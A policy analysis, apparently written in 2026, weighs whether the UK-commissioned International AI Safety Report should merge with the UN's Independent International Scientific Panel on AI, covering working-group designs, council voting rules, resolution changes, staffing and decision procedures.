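| The UN Panel leaves advanced-AI risk to the Safety Report | The Panel refers readers to the Safety Report on this subject | None known since the Panel began work |

No government appears to have publicly proposed any of these options. The UK left room for the first when it published the 2025 edition. Its January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, listed talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact among the discussions that would inform the choice of the report's permanent home. Three months later, Morse and colleagues noted that their design for the UN Panel would make it easier to combine the two reports, but they did not argue for doing so.

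Formal input has clearer support. Pouget and colleagues made the most developed proposal, a memorandum of understanding. The ICC wanted the Panel to collate work from the OECD and the AI safety institutes, a similar idea without the formal agreement. Pouget and colleagues also wanted the independent report to be valuable in its own right, even if the UN made little use of it.

Nobody seems to have argued publicly for ending the Safety Report, and Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, called in the UK's press release for the work to continue in the long term. But ending it is also the easiest option to choose by accident. If the UK commissions no further edition, the series will stop and nobody will have to defend the decision.

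The fourth option goes further than the two-track plan of 2024, under which the UN would still have drawn on its own sources about advanced AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since moved in the other direction by devoting its first thematic brief to loss of control. Its mandate covers the risks of AI in general, so its members could hardly leave out the most disputed ones. They could, however, write a short chapter on these risks and refer readers to the Safety Report for details.

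### What a risk group inside the UN could look like

Morse, Trager and Lall responded to the first draft of the UN resolution with a design for the Panel that shows where the Safety Report's subject could fit. The design had four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts. A member of the Panel's main expert committee would chair each group, and an organisation with relevant staff would serve as vice-chair.

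| Working group | Main subjects | Suggested vice-chair |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and risks | Malicious use, malfunctions, loss of control, thresholds for judging risk | UK AI institute, for the wider network of institutes |
| AI impacts | Jobs, the economy, privacy, climate | UNESCO |
| AI accessibility | Skills, adoption, help for countries with little AI capacity | UN Development Programme |
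| AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | Uses such as vaccine development and irrigation | ITU |

Even this design would divide the Safety Report, since its pages on labour markets would belong to the impacts group. The capabilities group's task would be harder than summarising research, because Morse and colleagues wanted it to produce an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for evaluating AI systems. Regulators argue about similar questions.

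Each group would publish a report, an update six months later, and special reports when something urgent happened. A group could release its text as a preliminary draft as soon as its own members approved it. The main committee, also 15 to 20 people, would use this material to write the annual report and would have to reach consensus on it.

The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three years. The council would approve the list of experts for the main committee before work began, and would later review the annual report. During that review, 27 votes could change the wording, and any single state could add a dissenting footnote. Morse and colleagues compared the council to those that govern civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have 36 and 35 states.

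The two-thirds rule protects the experts less than it appears to. Fourteen states could block a change to the text, which helps the experts if those states agree with them. But if the council could not reach consensus, it would also need 27 votes to approve the whole report. Fourteen unhappy states could therefore threaten to withhold approval in order to bargain for changes they lacked the votes to make.

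Much would depend on who held the seats. The bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134 of the UN's 193 members, or 69%. With the same share of the council, it would hold about 28 seats, one more than it needed to amend the report. All other countries would have about 12, two too few to block an amendment. The real balance would probably differ, because Morse and colleagues suggested three or four seats per region and a custom of including the leading AI countries. The bloc's members also have very different interests in AI and might rarely vote together on a technical finding.

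The early release of the working groups' drafts would limit the damage. If the council softened a finding about AI agents, readers could compare its version with what the specialists had already published. States would then mainly control the annual report, though they could influence the research summaries from the start through their power to approve experts.

The negotiators also considered giving states a voice through a "Plenary on AI". According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and provide input, and would have elected some members of the committee that appointed the experts. The negotiators dropped it before the Assembly adopted the resolution.

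### The case for one body

A single report could give negotiators an agreed starting point, so that they don't begin by arguing over whose experts to believe. Maria Ressa told reporters in July that she hoped the Preliminary Report would "bring us together to the same reality", according to the United Nations.

But a text becomes authoritative only if the important governments accept it. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that when the Assembly appointed the UN Panel, the US delegate said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. By Ressa's own figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. It has also withdrawn from the Safety Report's advisory panel, so neither body has its support now. Still, American officials can use the Safety Report without accepting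 a role for the UN, and a merger would take that choice away.

Universal membership is a better argument. Twenty-nine countries have a nominee in the process behind the Safety Report's detailed account of advanced AI, but the risks reach all 193 UN members. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, told member states in June that no country or company should write the rules for AI alone, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She was talking about rules, but it is reasonable to want the same for the evidence behind them.

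If the two merged under the present UN rules, however, the 29 countries, which include Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, would lose their right to comment on drafts, because no government has that right at the UN Panel. They would lose early access to the text without gaining any new say in who writes it, since each already has one vote on that.

A merger would also reduce the demands on experts and small governments. Reviewers would receive one request instead of two, and the three Panel members who advised on the 2026 Safety Report would no longer have to divide their time. A ministry with two people working on AI would have one report to read and one meeting to prepare for.

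A merger would save less reading than it seems, because the combined report would have to keep most of the Safety Report's pages or lose the depth that makes it useful. The two bodies could reduce their reviewers' workload in other ways, for example by agreeing on dates and sharing comments.

A merged body would also be responsible for correcting its own earlier judgements. At present, neither body has to reconcile the Safety Report's February judgement on loss of control with the UN Panel's September warning. A single body would have been under pressure to say whether the February judgement still held. The UN Panel could say so without a merger, by discussing that judgement in its next report and stating what has changed.

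### The case against one body

With only one assessment, governments would have no comparable report to check it against. They would have trouble noticing, for instance, that the evidence for an energy shortage was thin. But they would lose less than if the two groups were fully independent, because the groups share a leader and much of their evidence.

A merged body could replace part of this by publishing its internal disagreements. Morse and colleagues wanted working groups to represent all credible positions. This would help where members knew they disagreed, but it would do little about mistakes the whole group shared. The UN Panel has so far shown little of its members' disagreement.

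Politics is a more serious concern. With a single body, all international assessment of advanced AI would end if the General Assembly changed the UN Panel's terms or donors lost interest. Suppose each of the two existing bodies had a one-in-five chance of collapsing within three years, for unrelated reasons. Governments would have a 1 in 25 chance of losing both. If they had only one such body, their chance of being left with none would be five times as high.

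The real difference is probably smaller because some threats affect both bodies. A scandal about Yoshua Bengio would hurt both, and a general loss of interest in AI safety could end them. A merged body might also be sturdier than either is now, because it would have British money as well as a UN mandate. But damage to one body would not always spread to the other. Readers troubled by the conflicts of interest that Ahmed alleged at the UN Panel can still turn to the Safety Report.

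The UN panel is limited to non-military AI, and that limit would also apply to any work it absorbed. If researchers found that AI agents could plan attacks on a navy's computer systems, the Safety Report's chair could decide to cover the finding, but a UN working group would probably have to leave it out.

The Panel's members have written about cyberattacks despite the limit, so a working group could probably cover most published research on skills with both military and civilian uses. Covering how states themselves use those skills would be harder, and a government could cite the resolution to complain about any passage that came close to doing so.

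The last objection is that a large and varied panel would be slower and more cautious. Ressa gave this some support in June, when she told the Assembly that consensus had a drawback and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The UN Panel's record so far does not fit the objection well, since the Panel wrote its first report quickly and expressed more alarm about loss of control than there was in the Safety Report. Ressa seems to assume that negotiation mainly removes the most alarming claims, but it can also remove statements of doubt. Future reports might take longer once the members add outside review, and they would certainly take longer if states gained a right to approve the text.

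### What a merger would take

#### The sponsors' decision

The UK would have to agree first. Bengio and colleagues describe the series as mandated by the countries at Bletchley, but those countries have no standing committee or voting rule for ending it or handing it over. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable development think tank IISD, the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition too. The UK could consult the participating countries and then announce a decision, much as it did when it extended its own role in 2025.

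A country that objected could do little except withdraw its nominee or start another report. That might change if the AI summits had a permanent staff, which could take over decisions about the Safety Report that now fall to the UK. An Oxford Martin School briefing published in July 2026, with Bengio among its authors, called for a more durable summit secretariat.

Bengio should probably stay out of the decision. He would be advising one body on whether to hand its work to another that he helps to lead, and the terms of the transfer would determine how much authority he kept.

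#### The resolution

How much of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 would have to change depends on what the merger included.

| Change | New resolution needed? |
|---|---|
| Working group on advanced AI, made up of current members | No |
| Informal advice from the Safety Report's writers | No |
| Thematic brief that draws on the Safety Report | No |
| Outside experts as full members of a working group | Unclear |
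| A standing right for governments to comment on drafts | Probably |
| More than 40 Panel members | Yes |
| A council of states that can amend the report | Yes |
| Assessment of military AI | Yes |

The unclear case, whether the Safety Report's writers could take part in the Panel's working groups, matters most because there are 33 of them besides the chair, nearly as many as the Panel has members. The first draft of the resolution would have let the Panel invite outside experts to engage with its working groups. The UN General Assembly draft of June 2025 mentioned neither working groups nor outside experts. The adopted text separately permits the Panel to form working groups and to "consult informally with external experts". This would allow a Safety Report writer to advise a working group, but might not allow one to draft its conclusions and vote on them.

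Length would also be a problem. The Assembly asked for one annual "summary report", with thematic briefs as needed. A 220-page technical volume is too long to be a summary, so it would have to appear as a long brief or as supporting material.

The natural time for changes is the review of the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and the results will feed into that review. A government that wanted a merger could raise it there. The June 2025 draft would have required the Assembly to review the Panel, but under the final text it "may" consider whether to continue the Panel's terms, so the question could pass without a decision.

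Reopening the resolution for a technical reason would let other governments seek political changes too. The Plenary on AI, or something like the council of states, could return. Supporters of an independent scientific report might get their merger, but with the government control that negotiators left out in 2025.

#### Staff and money

The UK could lend its secretariat staff to the UN or pay for replacements, which would matter because the Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. Any UK contribution would have to be public, which would at least show how much the UK was spending.

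The Safety Report's secretariat might have to give up some of its role, because the UK government lets it advise on writers and coordinate edits, whereas the United Nations describes its own secretariat as "enabling". If the British staff moved to New York, they would also be farther from the institute's model testers, whose knowledge is a large part of what the secretariat offers.

UN agencies already compete for mandates on AI, as Oweke describes, and a well-funded team on advanced AI would give them another reason to compete. A dispute over the team could delay the first merged report.

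The published text would be the easiest thing to transfer, because the UK government already lets anyone reuse it. The Panel could adapt passages without waiting for a merger.

#### The last word

A merged body would have to adopt the Safety Report's rule that the chair decides, the UN Panel's rule of broad consensus, or some combination of the two.

If the whole Panel had to approve every sentence, a lawyer or an agricultural scientist could object to a technical finding about how models behave in tests. Such objections can be useful because outsiders notice unclear reasoning, but approving every sentence this way would make a long technical report very slow to finish. If a working group could publish without the Panel's approval, the other members would share responsibility for conclusions they had never accepted.

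Morse and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise. A working group could publish a preliminary draft under its own authority, but two-thirds of the main committee, or 14 members on a committee of 20, would have to approve the final version. The UN Panel could use a similar rule, with the whole membership approving only a short summary by consensus. It would need to publish the rule before the first dispute, while nobody knew whom the rule would favour.

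### What the UN Panel could do alone

The UN Panel could set up a working group on advanced AI at any time. It now has seven working groups, which average fewer than six members each if nobody belongs to more than one. The Safety Report's subjects are spread across at least six of them. The Panel's experts on AI science, security and reliability could form an eighth group for the 2027 report, or the existing groups could send members to a joint one.

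That group could ask the Safety Report's writers for advice as individuals. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel might create a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that UN working groups partner with the organisations best suited to each subject. The new group could send the writers its draft chapter and publish a list of those who commented, without giving them a vote or needing the UK government's signature.

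Money would limit even these modest steps. Bengio also asked member states to keep funding in-person meetings, such as the April retreat in Madrid. A joint session with the Safety Report's writers would cost more than an exchange of drafts, but it could take place online.

The Panel can test whether a small group with outside advice writes a better chapter on advanced AI than the one its members wrote in July. If it did this for the report due in May 2027, governments would have the result about four months before the review at which they could change the Panel's terms. The Panel cannot end the Safety Report, take over its staff or promise its government nominees a role at the UN.
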